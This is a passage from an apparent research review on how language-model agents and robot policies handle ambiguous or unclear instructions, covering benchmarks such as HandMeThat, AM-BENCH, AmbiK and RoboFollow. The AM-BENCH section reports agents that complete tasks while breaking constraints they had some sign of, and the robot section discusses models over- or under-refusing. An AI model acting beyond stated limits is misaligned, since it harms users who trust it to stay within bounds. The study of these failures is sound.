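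The hand-written rule has no list of goals, so it can sometimes help with a task that nobody anticipated. If someone is gathering candles for a power cut and asks for "the one on the shelf", the rule brings another candle. FISER may also do this if it has learned that people often want more of what they have been handling. But it may have learned only which objects go together in its 25 training templates. Researchers could test this by training FISER on 20 of the templates and comparing it with the rule on the other five.

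## Large language models: guessing and asking

A large language model has learned from its training text which household objects tend to go together, so it might guess what someone is doing without 100,000 practice episodes. But on HandMeThat's second edition, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo did worse than the hand-written rule at every level, even with a list of possible goals in its prompt.

### GPT-4 Turbo with four prompts

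Wan, Wu and colleagues gave the model a description of the whole room, the person's actions and her request, and asked it for a list of actions. The plain prompt added little besides the command format. A second prompt also included a reminder to open closed containers, all 25 goals in plain English, and one solved example, the request for "the dusty one". The other two prompts split the reasoning into stages, as FISER does. One asked the model to name the object before listing actions, and the other asked it to name the person's task as well.

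| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 72% | 16% | 5% | 9% |
| With goals and an example | 82% | 25% | 13% | 9% |
| Also naming the object first | 80% | 36% | 18% | 17% |
| Also naming the task and the object first | 77% | 34% | 17% | 20% |
| Seq2Seq agent | 30.4% | 28.8% | 12.8% | 14.8% |
| Heuristic agent | 100% | 64.0% | 39.2% | 29.2% |

GPT-4 Turbo's weakness is almost the reverse of the Seq2Seq agent's. With the plain prompt, it succeeded more than twice as often as the Seq2Seq agent on clear requests but fell 13 points behind it at level 2, as one would expect from an agent whose main problem is ambiguity.

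The calculation that showed no special weakness on ambiguous requests in the Seq2Seq agent does show one in GPT-4 Turbo. Based on the 80% success rate at level 1 with staged reasoning, it predicts 51%, 31% and 23% at levels 2 to 4. GPT-4 Turbo's best results at levels 2 and 3 were 36% and 18%. The shortfall is small enough to be explained by chance only at level 4.

Naming the object first helped on ambiguous requests and made no real difference on clear ones. The percentages are whole numbers, so each level probably had about 100 episodes. With that few, the gain at any one level could be luck, but the three gains together probably aren't.

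It is less clear that the staging itself caused the improvement, because the staged prompts also included a written explanation of the solved example. It said that the person has been handling documents, so she probably wants another document, which is the heuristic agent's rule applied to one case. Even with this explanation in its prompt, GPT-4 Turbo scored 28 points below the heuristic agent at level 2.

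### A radish for the soup

Wan, Wu and colleagues also examined 100 level 2 episodes to see how the model failed when it used staged reasoning. About 20% had planning errors, such as going to a place where the object wasn't, leaving out a step or trying an impossible action. That matches the 20% failure rate at level 1, where planning is almost the only thing that can go wrong.

In other episodes, the model brought the person an object that was already where she wanted it, sometimes the one she had just put down.

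The model could also get the person's intention wrong through sensible reasoning. In one case it inferred that the person was preparing soup and fetched a radish, because some soups contain radish. But nobody cooks in the second edition, so someone carrying soup is more likely to be clearing away leftovers.

Wan, Wu and colleagues suggest that what a model learns from online text may differ from what this task requires. That explanation works well for the plain prompt but less well for the staged prompts, which listed all 25 goals, none involving cooking. The model therefore had enough information to rule out the ingredient theory but didn't use it.

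The hand-written rule can't make this mistake because it contains nothing about what goes into soup, so it would look for more soup. In a real kitchen the radish might have been the better guess, so this failure counts against the benchmark as well as the model.

Wan, Wu and colleagues then made the task easier by removing objects unrelated to the person's goal. With only relevant objects left, GPT-4 Turbo still succeeded less than 85% of the time, and its success rate fell steeply as they put the others back. They conclude that the model can't pick out the relevant parts of a crowded room.

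However, removing irrelevant objects both shortens the text and removes wrong answers. If the sofa holds a document and a sock and she is boxing up documents, taking away the sock turns a level 2 request into a level 1 request. On level 1 requests, which have no ambiguity, the model succeeded about 80% of the time even with the full room description, so long descriptions alone don't seem to make it fail. A cleaner test would remove only the irrelevant objects that don't fit her words, which would shorten the text without changing the ambiguity.

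### GPT-5 on a different sample

In October 2026, Hosseynzadeh and colleagues reported results for GPT-5 and three smaller models on their goal-balanced sample of 400 episodes. They used FISER-style prompting and ran each episode three times.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.3% | 18.0% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 77.3% | 15.0% | 8.4% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 63.3% | 7.3% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
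| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 21.7% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 3.7% |

The strongest model's success rate was 60 points higher than the weakest model's on clear requests, but only 12 points higher at level 2 and about 4 points higher at levels 3 and 4. The larger models' advantage on this test is mostly in finding and fetching things.

The study mainly tested whether images of the scene would help models do better. For each of the person's actions, one model wrote a short description and an image generator turned it into a picture. GPT-5 received these along with the original text and succeeded in 83.0%, 18.3%, 7.0% and 8.0% of episodes at the four levels. None of the 16 comparisons, across four models and four levels, showed a significant difference.

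This isn't very surprising, since a picture made from the text can't add facts to it. The strongest sign of a benefit was that the small Qwen model's level 2 rate rose from 6.0% to 13.3% when it received pictures without the written descriptions. The experiment included eight such comparisons, so a gain of this size could easily be due to chance.

The figures for GPT-5 and GPT-4 Turbo are not comparable. GPT-5 appears to do only half as well at levels 2 to 4, although it is the stronger model.

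One difference is the mix of goals. HandMeThat has roughly 5,000 episodes for each goal template and 78,488 episodes at level 2, so a single template can make up at most about 6.4% of that level. In the balanced sample, each template makes up 4%. Returning to the original mix could therefore raise GPT-5's level 2 rate by a factor of at most 1.6, from 18% to 29%, and only if all its successes came from the most common goals. That is still below GPT-4 Turbo's 36%, so the mix of goals probably explains only part of the gap at that level. Levels 3 and 4 have far fewer episodes, so a few goals could dominate them, and the mix might explain the whole gap.

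The prompts also differed. GPT-4 Turbo always saw the same solved example with its reasoning written out, whereas GPT-5 saw two solved episodes drawn at random from the sample. Hosseynzadeh and colleagues describe the input as the room, the actions and the request in the original format, so it is unclear whether GPT-5 also had the list of goals. GPT-5's results are similar to GPT-4 Turbo's without the list (16%, 5% and 9%).

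Finally, GPT-5 succeeded if it identified the correct target object within seven steps, while GPT-4 Turbo had to carry out what the person wanted in four or five. If the newer scoring accepts only one object, a model is marked down for choosing another that would have worked just as well.

Running the hand-written rule on the same 400 episodes would show whether the sample is unusually hard, and would take almost no effort. There seem to be no published HandMeThat results for models newer than GPT-5, which is more than a year old, so it is unknown how well current models handle these requests.

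### The question nobody could ask

People often deal with an unclear request by asking about it. Ivanova and colleagues cite research in which clarifications made up about 4% of spontaneous conversation and 11% of exchanges where one person followed another's instructions.

HandMeThat's simulated person can answer questions, but Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum turned this feature off, even for their human participants, because none of the learned agents could use it. The level 4 scores therefore measure only how well people and agents guess without asking.

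Switching the option on would raise the problem of what a question should cost. A four-action delivery scores 96 points and a failure $-40$, so if the agent's best guess has probability $p$ of being right, a question that settles the matter is worth

$$136\,(1-p)$$

points, minus whatever the question costs. Even at 90% confidence, that is 13.6 points. If a question cost one point, like an ordinary action, the agent should ask unless it was more than 99% sure. A robot like that would do very well on the benchmark and be exhausting to live with.

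### Unclear goals and unclear limits

The most detailed recent evidence on unclear instructions comes from *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which includes seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks, such as setting folder permissions or transcribing audio. One version contains everything the agent needs. In the other six, the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints (what the agent may not do) are ambiguous or missing.

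One study tested five language models, each in four harnesses, the programs that supply a model with information and run its tools. Every combination was run three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. An agent succeeded only if it finished the intended task and kept to all the constraints, including any the instructions left out.

| Version of the task | Finished | Kept to the constraints | Both | Both, if someone had answered its questions (estimate) |
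|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Averaged over the ambiguous and missing versions, an unclear goal cut the completion rate by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear constraints cut it by only 2.1 points but reduced compliance by 73.0. An agent with an unclear goal tends to leave the work visibly unfinished, while one with unclear constraints finishes the work without any sign that it has, for example, opened a file it was supposed to leave alone.

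The zero for missing constraints is weak evidence against the agents, because no agent can be expected to follow a rule that nobody gave it. These cases resemble the HandMeThat episodes in which the simulated person wants the dusty book for no reason and doesn't say so. The result for ambiguous constraints is stronger evidence, because those agents had some indication of a limit and broke it more than half the time.

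Success on clear instructions was also a poor predictor of success on unclear ones. The two GPT models tested had the highest success rates with complete instructions but the two lowest average rates across the six unclear versions.

Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs, so Huang and colleagues estimated what answers would have been worth. Wherever an agent asked something, they replaced its result with the average for the same model and harness on the complete version of the task:

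$$J^{\text{clar}} = (1-C)\,J + C\,F.$$

$C$ is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it didn't, $J$ is its actual success or failure, and $F$ is the average success rate on the complete version. This generously assumes that a single answer would have restored everything missing.

The estimates also give a rough idea of how often agents asked. If the agents that asked would otherwise have failed, answers would have raised their success rate from zero to about 76.5%. The gain of 24.1 points with the goal missing therefore means that they asked in about 31% of those runs. The same arithmetic gives about 9% with the goal ambiguous and 4% with the constraints missing. An agent with no goal has little choice but to ask, whereas one with a vague goal can pick an interpretation and continue. An agent has no reason to ask about a rule if nothing suggests that the rule exists.

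The harness, which is the software around the model, affected how often agents asked for clarification more than the model did. Agents in one harness, NullClaw, asked in 26.6% of the unclear runs on average, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. Part of an agent's tendency to guess therefore depends on software that is much easier to change than the model.

### Robots that hardly ever decline

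Models that plan for robots have the same habit. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) paired 1,250 photographs from robot datasets with 6,069 commands that a robot shouldn't simply carry out. Some are impossible, like putting a keyboard inside a cup, and others lack information. The study counted a response as correct if the model declined or asked for clarification.

The best of six models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did so on 39.0% of the commands. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google built for robots, managed 16.5%, and GPT-5.4 managed 12.9%. The averages across all six models varied a good deal with the reason for the problem:

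| Problem with the command | Example | Declined or asked |
|---|---|---|
| The object isn't there | "Give me the rubber duck" | 41.3% |
| It depends on personal taste | "Hand me my favorite drink" | 25.0% |
| It doesn't identify the object or place | "Move that over there" | 12.0% |
| Several objects fit | "Move the wooden block to the edge of the table" | 2.6% |

GPT-5.4 picked an object on all 420 commands in the last group. Giving a model more time to reason didn't help. GPT-5.4 Mini declined or asked 14.2% of the time with reasoning turned off and 9.8% with it set to high. Yeke and colleagues suspect that extra reasoning helps a model construct a plan that looks workable.

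The 2.6% is less alarming than it looks, because someone who asks for a wooden block to be moved when several are on the table may well be happy with any of them. If so, the request is level 1 in HandMeThat's terms, and taking the nearest block is the right response. The test doesn't record what anyone wanted, so it scores every such choice as a mistake. The results for "my favorite drink" and "move that over there" are harder to defend.

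The standard prompt probably lowered the rates too. It instructed the model to describe how it would complete the task and never mentioned asking as an option. When Yeke and colleagues added a policy on when to decline, the rate on a sample of 1,000 commands rose from 18.2% to 90.8% for Gemini Robotics and from 15.4% to 88.3% for GPT-5.4 Mini. Adding examples raised the rates to 93.6% and 88.6%. So the models can often detect a bad command, but by default they go ahead with it.

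It is unclear how much of that improvement is useful, because the robot should query or refuse every command in the benchmark. A robot that refused everything would score 100%, so the results can't distinguish a model that has become more careful from one that now also objects to reasonable requests.

### When never asking wins

AmbiK, the collection of kitchen tasks by Ivanova and colleagues, can show when a robot asks too many questions. Each of its 1,000 ambiguous tasks is paired with an unambiguous one, and only 420 of the ambiguous tasks call for a question. Those 420 depend on personal preference, such as whether to pour coffee into the glass mug or the ceramic one. The robot should be able to resolve the other 580 using common sense or basic safety knowledge. For example, someone who asks for food to be heated doesn't need to specify a microwave-safe plate.

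Ivanova and colleagues tested several ways of deciding when to ask, using GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two small Llama models, all of which are now old. Three of the methods use conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns a model's confidence scores into a shortlist of options. It uses solved tasks to set a cut-off so that the options above it should include the right one about 80% of the time. If more than one option scores above the cut-off, the robot asks.

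In practice, the shortlists had little to do with the ambiguity. With KnowNo, the best known of these methods, the GPT models never asked, probably because they put nearly all their confidence in a single option. With LofreeCP, another of the methods, Llama-2 asked almost every time, while GPT-4 asked on 22% of the clear tasks and only 18% of the preference tasks, where it should have asked more often.

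A much simpler method asks the model for one action and a label, "certain" or "uncertain". It usually did better at naming the intended action. With GPT-4, its answers contained 69% of the expected keywords on clear tasks and 33% on preference tasks, compared with 9% and 2% for KnowNo.

This comparison may be unreliable. The study counts a robot as asking only if several options remain, so a method that offers one option never gets credit for asking, even when it labels its answer "uncertain". A baseline that also requests one action, but without the label, scored exactly zero with every model. That score is hard to believe for GPT-4 on clear tasks and suggests a fault in the scoring.

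No published test seems to compare a fixed rule with a robot trained to ask, but these figures can be compared with the simplest rule, which is never to ask. On the full set of 2,000 tasks, that rule makes the right decision on the 1,000 clear ones and the 580 that common sense or safety settles, or 79% in all. When the published rates are weighted the same way, the best result for any method that ever asked is about 74%, from a Llama model that asked on about 8% of both clear and ambiguous tasks. Never asking is still wrong on all 420 tasks where the person had a preference that a question would have revealed.

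## Robot policies that read the scene instead of the command

Many learned robot policies do well in tests without using the command they were given, because the scene alone shows what the task is. The weakness only appears when someone asks for a different task in the same scene.

Most of these policies are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements for a robot arm. Developers usually start with a network that already handles images and text, then train it by behaviour cloning on recordings of people operating the robot.

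Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, trace the problem to how people make these recordings. An operator often repeats one task in a fixed scene. If a cabinet appears only when the task is to open it, the network can learn to open any cabinet it sees, and the sentence adds nothing. In symbols, with images $v$, instruction $\ell$ and action $a$,

$$I(\ell; a \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v).$$

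The left side is the information the instruction adds about the action once the images are known. It can't be larger than the right side, which is the remaining uncertainty about the instruction. If every scene comes with only one instruction, both sides are zero, and the network can learn to copy the recordings without using the words.

When the scene alone determines the right action, a policy can ignore its instructions and still score close to 100%. This is nearly the reverse of the problem with conflicting labels, which lower an agent's score because the same input has several right answers even with the command included.

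### Scene entropy

*RoboFollow* measures how much a set of training scenes leaves for the instruction to settle. Its scene entropy is the average uncertainty about the task $T$ for someone who knows only the starting scene $S$:

$$H(T \mid S) = \sum_s p(s)\, H(T \mid S = s).$$

Here $p(s)$ is the share of demonstrations that come from scene $s$, and $H(T \mid S = s)$ is the entropy, in bits, of the tasks demonstrated there.

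If every task has the same number of demonstrations, this simplifies to

$$H(T \mid S) = \sum_s \frac{K_s}{K} \log_2 K_s,$$

where $K_s$ is the number of tasks in scene $s$ and $K$ is the total. A scene with one task contributes nothing. RoboFollow has 75 tasks in six groups of 16, 16, 16, 16, 7 and 4. The base-2 logarithms of 16, 7 and 4 are 4, about 2.807 and 2, so the scene entropy is

$$\frac{(4 \times 16) \times 4 + 7 \times 2.807 + 4 \times 2}{75} \approx 3.782 \text{ bits.}$$

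The list in the paper's main text has one 16 too many, which would make 91 tasks, but the appendix uses the right numbers.

The comparison is with LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Its entropy averages 0.880 bits over four suites of ten tasks each, but the suites differ widely. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) reads the scenes from LIBERO's task files. In the Goal suite, all ten tasks share one scene, so the entropy is $\log_2 10$, or 3.322 bits. In the Object suite, each task has its own scene. The Long suite has nine scenes, one of which is shared by two tasks. The Spatial suite always asks for a bowl to go on a plate, but each task starts from a different arrangement, which is enough to identify the right bowl.

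Lian and colleagues trained one policy with LIBERO's instructions and another without them. The results follow the entropy closely:

| LIBERO suite | Scene entropy, in bits | Success without instructions | Success with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0 | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| Object | 0 | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Long | 0.200 | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| Goal | 3.322 | 9.8% | 97.4% |

The 9.8% is about what a policy would score by picking one of the ten tasks at random. Without the command, the Goal suite's labels conflict, because one scene has ten right answers.

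### Giving a familiar scene a new instruction

A policy trained with instructions might still use them when it doesn't need to. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) tested this by keeping LIBERO's starting scenes but replacing the instruction with one for another task that was possible in the same scene.

A policy called OpenVLA-OFT carried out the new instruction 97% of the time in the Goal suite. In the Object suite, the same design did so at most 1% of the time and nearly always completed the scene's usual task instead. Replacing the instruction with gibberish barely affected its success on the usual task.

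The training data doesn't fully determine this behaviour. π0.5, a policy from Physical Intelligence, also scored 97% in the Goal suite. In the Object suite, however, it followed the new instruction 28% of the time, did the usual task 30% of the time, and did neither 42% of the time. The words affected its movements, but often not in a useful way.

Xie and Alanwar also tried to make a policy ignore its instructions. They painted a small square in the corner of every training image from the Goal suite, using a different colour for each task. The image alone then identified the task, so by the entropy argument the policy no longer needed the words. It still followed a conflicting instruction 92% of the time, compared with 93% for a policy trained without the squares.

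They suggest that the network already had a way to use the words from its earlier training, so it never needed to learn the squares. A small square may also be harder to notice than a whole arrangement of objects. Either way, low scene entropy lets a policy ignore its instructions but doesn't force it to.

### RoboFollow's four levels

High scene entropy has a limitation too. It forces a policy to tell instructions apart, but the policy could do this by memorising a movement for each sentence. RoboFollow therefore tests policies at four levels. In one example, the training instruction is to pick up "the block to the right of the red ball":

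- L0 uses the training layout and instruction.
- L1 keeps the instruction but swaps the red ball with a green one, so a different block is now the right answer.
- L2 keeps the training layout but calls the original block "the block to the left of the red cylinder". The training instructions include "left" and "red cylinder", but not this combination.
- L3 changes both the layout and the instruction.

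The correct movements all appear in training, so the policy doesn't need a new physical skill. RoboFollow also gives two scores for each stage of a task. The intent score measures whether the robot goes for the right object, place or action, and the execution score measures whether it completes that stage. A robot that reaches for the right block but drops it can still get credit for intent.

These are π0.5's scores on the scene that tests spatial relations, along with a control in which the instruction was left empty:

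| Level | Intent | Execution | Intent with no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, familiar layout and instruction | 99.1% | 98.5% | 16.0% |
| L1, objects swapped | 45.5% | 43.8% | 0.5% |
| L2, instruction recombined | 58.0% | 58.0% | 16.6% |
| L3, both changed | 44.9% | 43.8% | 17.4% |

Intent and execution scores fall together, so the main problem is that the robot goes for the wrong thing. π0.5 does use the instruction, since its intent score at L0 drops from 99.1% to 16.0% in the control without one. But the instruction works partly as a label for a familiar movement. An older policy, π0, fits this description even better, scoring 98.2% at L0 and zero at L1.

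The training set makes such labels easy to learn. The 16 training instructions for this scene use only three phrases for the block to pick up, and each phrase always refers to a block in nearly the same place, because the objects move by only 1 or 2 cm between demonstrations. A policy needs the words to fit this data, but it can match each phrase to a place without understanding "to the right of". A hand-written rule with access to the objects' positions would have no trouble at L1, because it would look up the red ball's current position.

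### Reaching for where the object used to be

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same behavior in LIBERO and located part of its cause inside π0.5. They tested six policies on five tasks from the Object suite and recorded where the gripper first closed.

Zhang and colleagues asked robot policies for a different object in a familiar scene. Three policies, including OpenVLA-OFT, went to where the scene's original task usually took them, which the researchers call a scene shortcut. π0, its variant π0-FAST and, in most runs, π0.5 went to where the newly requested object had been in training, even though it was now somewhere else. The researchers call this an instruction shortcut, in which the policy responds to the words but doesn't use them to find the object.

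In π0.5, the words can affect the movement by two routes. One goes through the image, where the network links the object's name to its current position, and the other goes straight from the words to the movement. Zhang and colleagues blocked each route in turn over 200 runs with moved objects. π0.5 reached the right object in 29 runs with neither route blocked, in none with the image route blocked, and in 64 with the direct route blocked.

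So π0.5 often had the information it needed, but the direct route sent the arm to the old place. In the original scenes, π0.5 reached the right object in 199 of 200 runs even without the direct route. The conflict hadn't appeared in training because both routes led to the same place there.

Zhang and colleagues then strengthened the first route and cancelled the second, without retraining the policy. Across all ten Object tasks with moved objects, success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%, while on the ordinary LIBERO tasks it fell only from 96.7% to 95.2%. They chose the settings partly by using starting positions that were also in the final test, which may have improved the results slightly. The method also failed for objects that the network couldn't locate by name, such as a bottle of barbecue sauce.

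An earlier fix, from *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026), compares the policy's output with and without the instruction and exaggerates the difference. It reduced failures when familiar scenes came with alternative instructions. But exaggerating the effect of the whole instruction also strengthens the direct route. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, π0.5 reached a can of soup that had been moved in 21 of 50 runs without the fix and in only 5 with it.

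### Fixes that did not close the gap

RoboFollow tried several remedies on a scene where instructions describe objects by colour, size, shape and position. These are the intent scores after training on that scene alone:

| Policy | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 93.6% | 75.7% | 37.8% | 45.8% |
| π0.5, instruction's effect exaggerated | 55.9% | 50.4% | 31.2% | 31.2% |
| Policy built on Qwen3-VL | 67.9% | 6.3% | 31.1% | 14.8% |
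| The same, also trained on questions about the scene | 68.2% | 0.0% | 21.8% | 0.0% |
| LangForce | 65.1% | 6.3% | 18.6% | 0.0% |

Qwen3-VL, a model that handles images and text, correctly answered 19 of 20 questions about the objects in this scene. The corresponding part of π0.5 answered only 3 correctly after training. The policy built on Qwen3-VL still did worse than π0.5 at every level, so being able to describe a scene doesn't guarantee that a robot will act on the description. The two policies also differ in design and earlier training, which may account for some of the gap.

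Lian and colleagues developed the LangForce training method to make actions depend more on the instruction. It had raised average success from 55.2% to 66.5% on another benchmark, SimplerEnv, but it may have had less to fix on RoboFollow, where the training scenes already require the policy to use the instruction. Strengthening the link between a sentence and a movement also doesn't teach the policy what a new combination of words means, a problem the networks in gSCAN also had.

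Doubling the demonstrations from 25 to 50 per task helped only slightly, raising π0.5's score by 5.2 percentage points at L0 and 4.3 at L2. The gap between the two levels stayed about the same. Using five wordings of each instruction instead of one raised the L3 score from 41.5% to 53.0% but made almost no difference at L2.

RoboFollow did not test training on more layouts, which seems the most direct remedy for L1. If the red ball's position varied across the demonstrations, a policy that memorised one position would no longer fit them.

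### A small test on a real robot

RoboFollow also includes a pilot with π0.5 on a real robot arm. The robot succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts at instructions from its training and in 6 of 40 attempts at new instructions about the same objects.

The two sets contained different tasks, so difficulty could explain part of the difference, although the new set had more picking and less stacking, which should have made it easier. On picking tasks alone, the robot succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts with training instructions and 6 of 30 with new ones. But each set had only eight instructions, with five attempts at each, and the pilot didn't score intent separately.

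The six successes are also weaker evidence of understanding than they look, because a robot with a habit of reaching for the blue cube could have produced all of them. Four came from "pick up the blue cube" and two from "pick up the larger blue object", which seem to refer to the same cube. In one of the failures, the robot reached for the blue cube when told to pick up the red one.

### Changing one word

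Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *HandsOn*, ran a more direct check on four policies for robots with human-like hands. They took 500 recorded episodes of a task in which the instruction names which of two balls to put in a bowl. They then changed the instruction to name the other ball and measured how far this shifted the palm position predicted for one second later. Because the predictions are partly random, they also measured how much two predictions for the same instruction differed.

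| Policy | Shift when the name changed | Difference with the same instruction |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 14.8 cm | 7.0 cm |
| DM0.5 | 17.0 cm | 8.2 cm |
| HY-Embodied | 7.3 cm | 8.8 cm |
| LingBot-VLA | 8.5 cm | 8.1 cm |

For the last two policies, changing the name in the command had about as much effect as rerunning the policy with the same command. Low scene entropy doesn't seem to explain this. A simple classifier that predicted the named ball from the starting layout was right 53% of the time, barely better than the 52% it would get by always choosing the more commonly named ball.

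A possible explanation is that LingBot-VLA may have memorised particular scenes, since the recordings included episodes from its training. In a follow-up on 314 of the starting images, it headed for the correct ball 74% of the time with the original instruction, and for the same ball 71% of the time when the instruction named the other one. For an earlier version with less training, the figure was 55% in both cases, which fits this explanation. The check covers only one task and measures predicted movements, so it doesn't show how often the policies would have delivered the wrong ball.

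### Shorter instructions

*VagueBench* points to a different weakness, which is that some agents need instructions to include words that the scene makes unnecessary. It contains 1,303 pairs of household instructions, each with a full version and a shorter one, such as "heat up the bread with the microwave" and "heat the bread". Three people had to agree that each shorter version still had only one meaning in its scene.

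The agents were planners built on general models that handle images and text, not policies that control an arm directly. Their success rate fell by an average of 8 percentage points across six agents. GPT-4o fell from 49.1% to 39.5%, and Qwen2.5-VL with 72 billion parameters fell from 43.5% to 28.4%. The smallest Qwen model fell only from 1.9% to 1.8%, but its success rate was already too low to fall much.

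Prompting the large Qwen model to focus on the target object and its final state reduced its relative loss from 35% to 11%. Its success rate with the full instructions also fell, from 43.5% to 40.0%. The model could therefore handle many of the shorter requests, but didn't by default.

The drop was larger on a real robot arm, from 77.8% to 45.9% over 270 attempts. Ordinary ambiguity may explain part of it, however, because some of the shortened instructions are arguably less clear than the originals. One changes "put the two earphones from red and blue cubes on the table" to "put the earphones on the table", which no longer specifies how many earphones to move.

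### Whether broader data helps

The main reply to these results is that the policies learned from too narrow a range of scenes. Physical Intelligence makes this case in *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), which describes a later model. The paper agrees that a model will often ignore language if the robot always does the same thing in a given scene. The model learned from many robots and homes, videos of people, and failed attempts as well as good ones. Its training prompts also described each step and how well the robot had performed, and some included a picture of the result the robot should reach next.

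Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 on instructions that went against its training data, in which the robot always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. When asked to do the reverse, π0.7 did much better than the earlier π0.5 and π0.6. It could also move food from the microwave to the fridge after training only on moving it from the fridge to the microwave, but it needed generated pictures of the intended result to do this well. In four kitchens and two bedrooms that were new to it, π0.7 beat the older models on sequences of three to six instructions.

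These comparisons don't isolate the effect of broader data, because the model's design and prompts changed too. A more controlled experiment compared removing the most varied 20% of the robot data with removing a random 20%. Removing the varied data hurt performance much more on short tasks the robot hadn't practised, such as wiping headphones. This is good evidence that variety matters, though the experiment tested new skills rather than whether the robot follows an instruction that contradicts a familiar scene.

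Success on new tasks was typically 60% to 80%, compared with over 90% on many familiar ones. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset is so large that they can't be sure which tasks are truly new. RoboFollow did not test π0.7, so it is unclear whether the model would still find the right block if someone swapped the balls.
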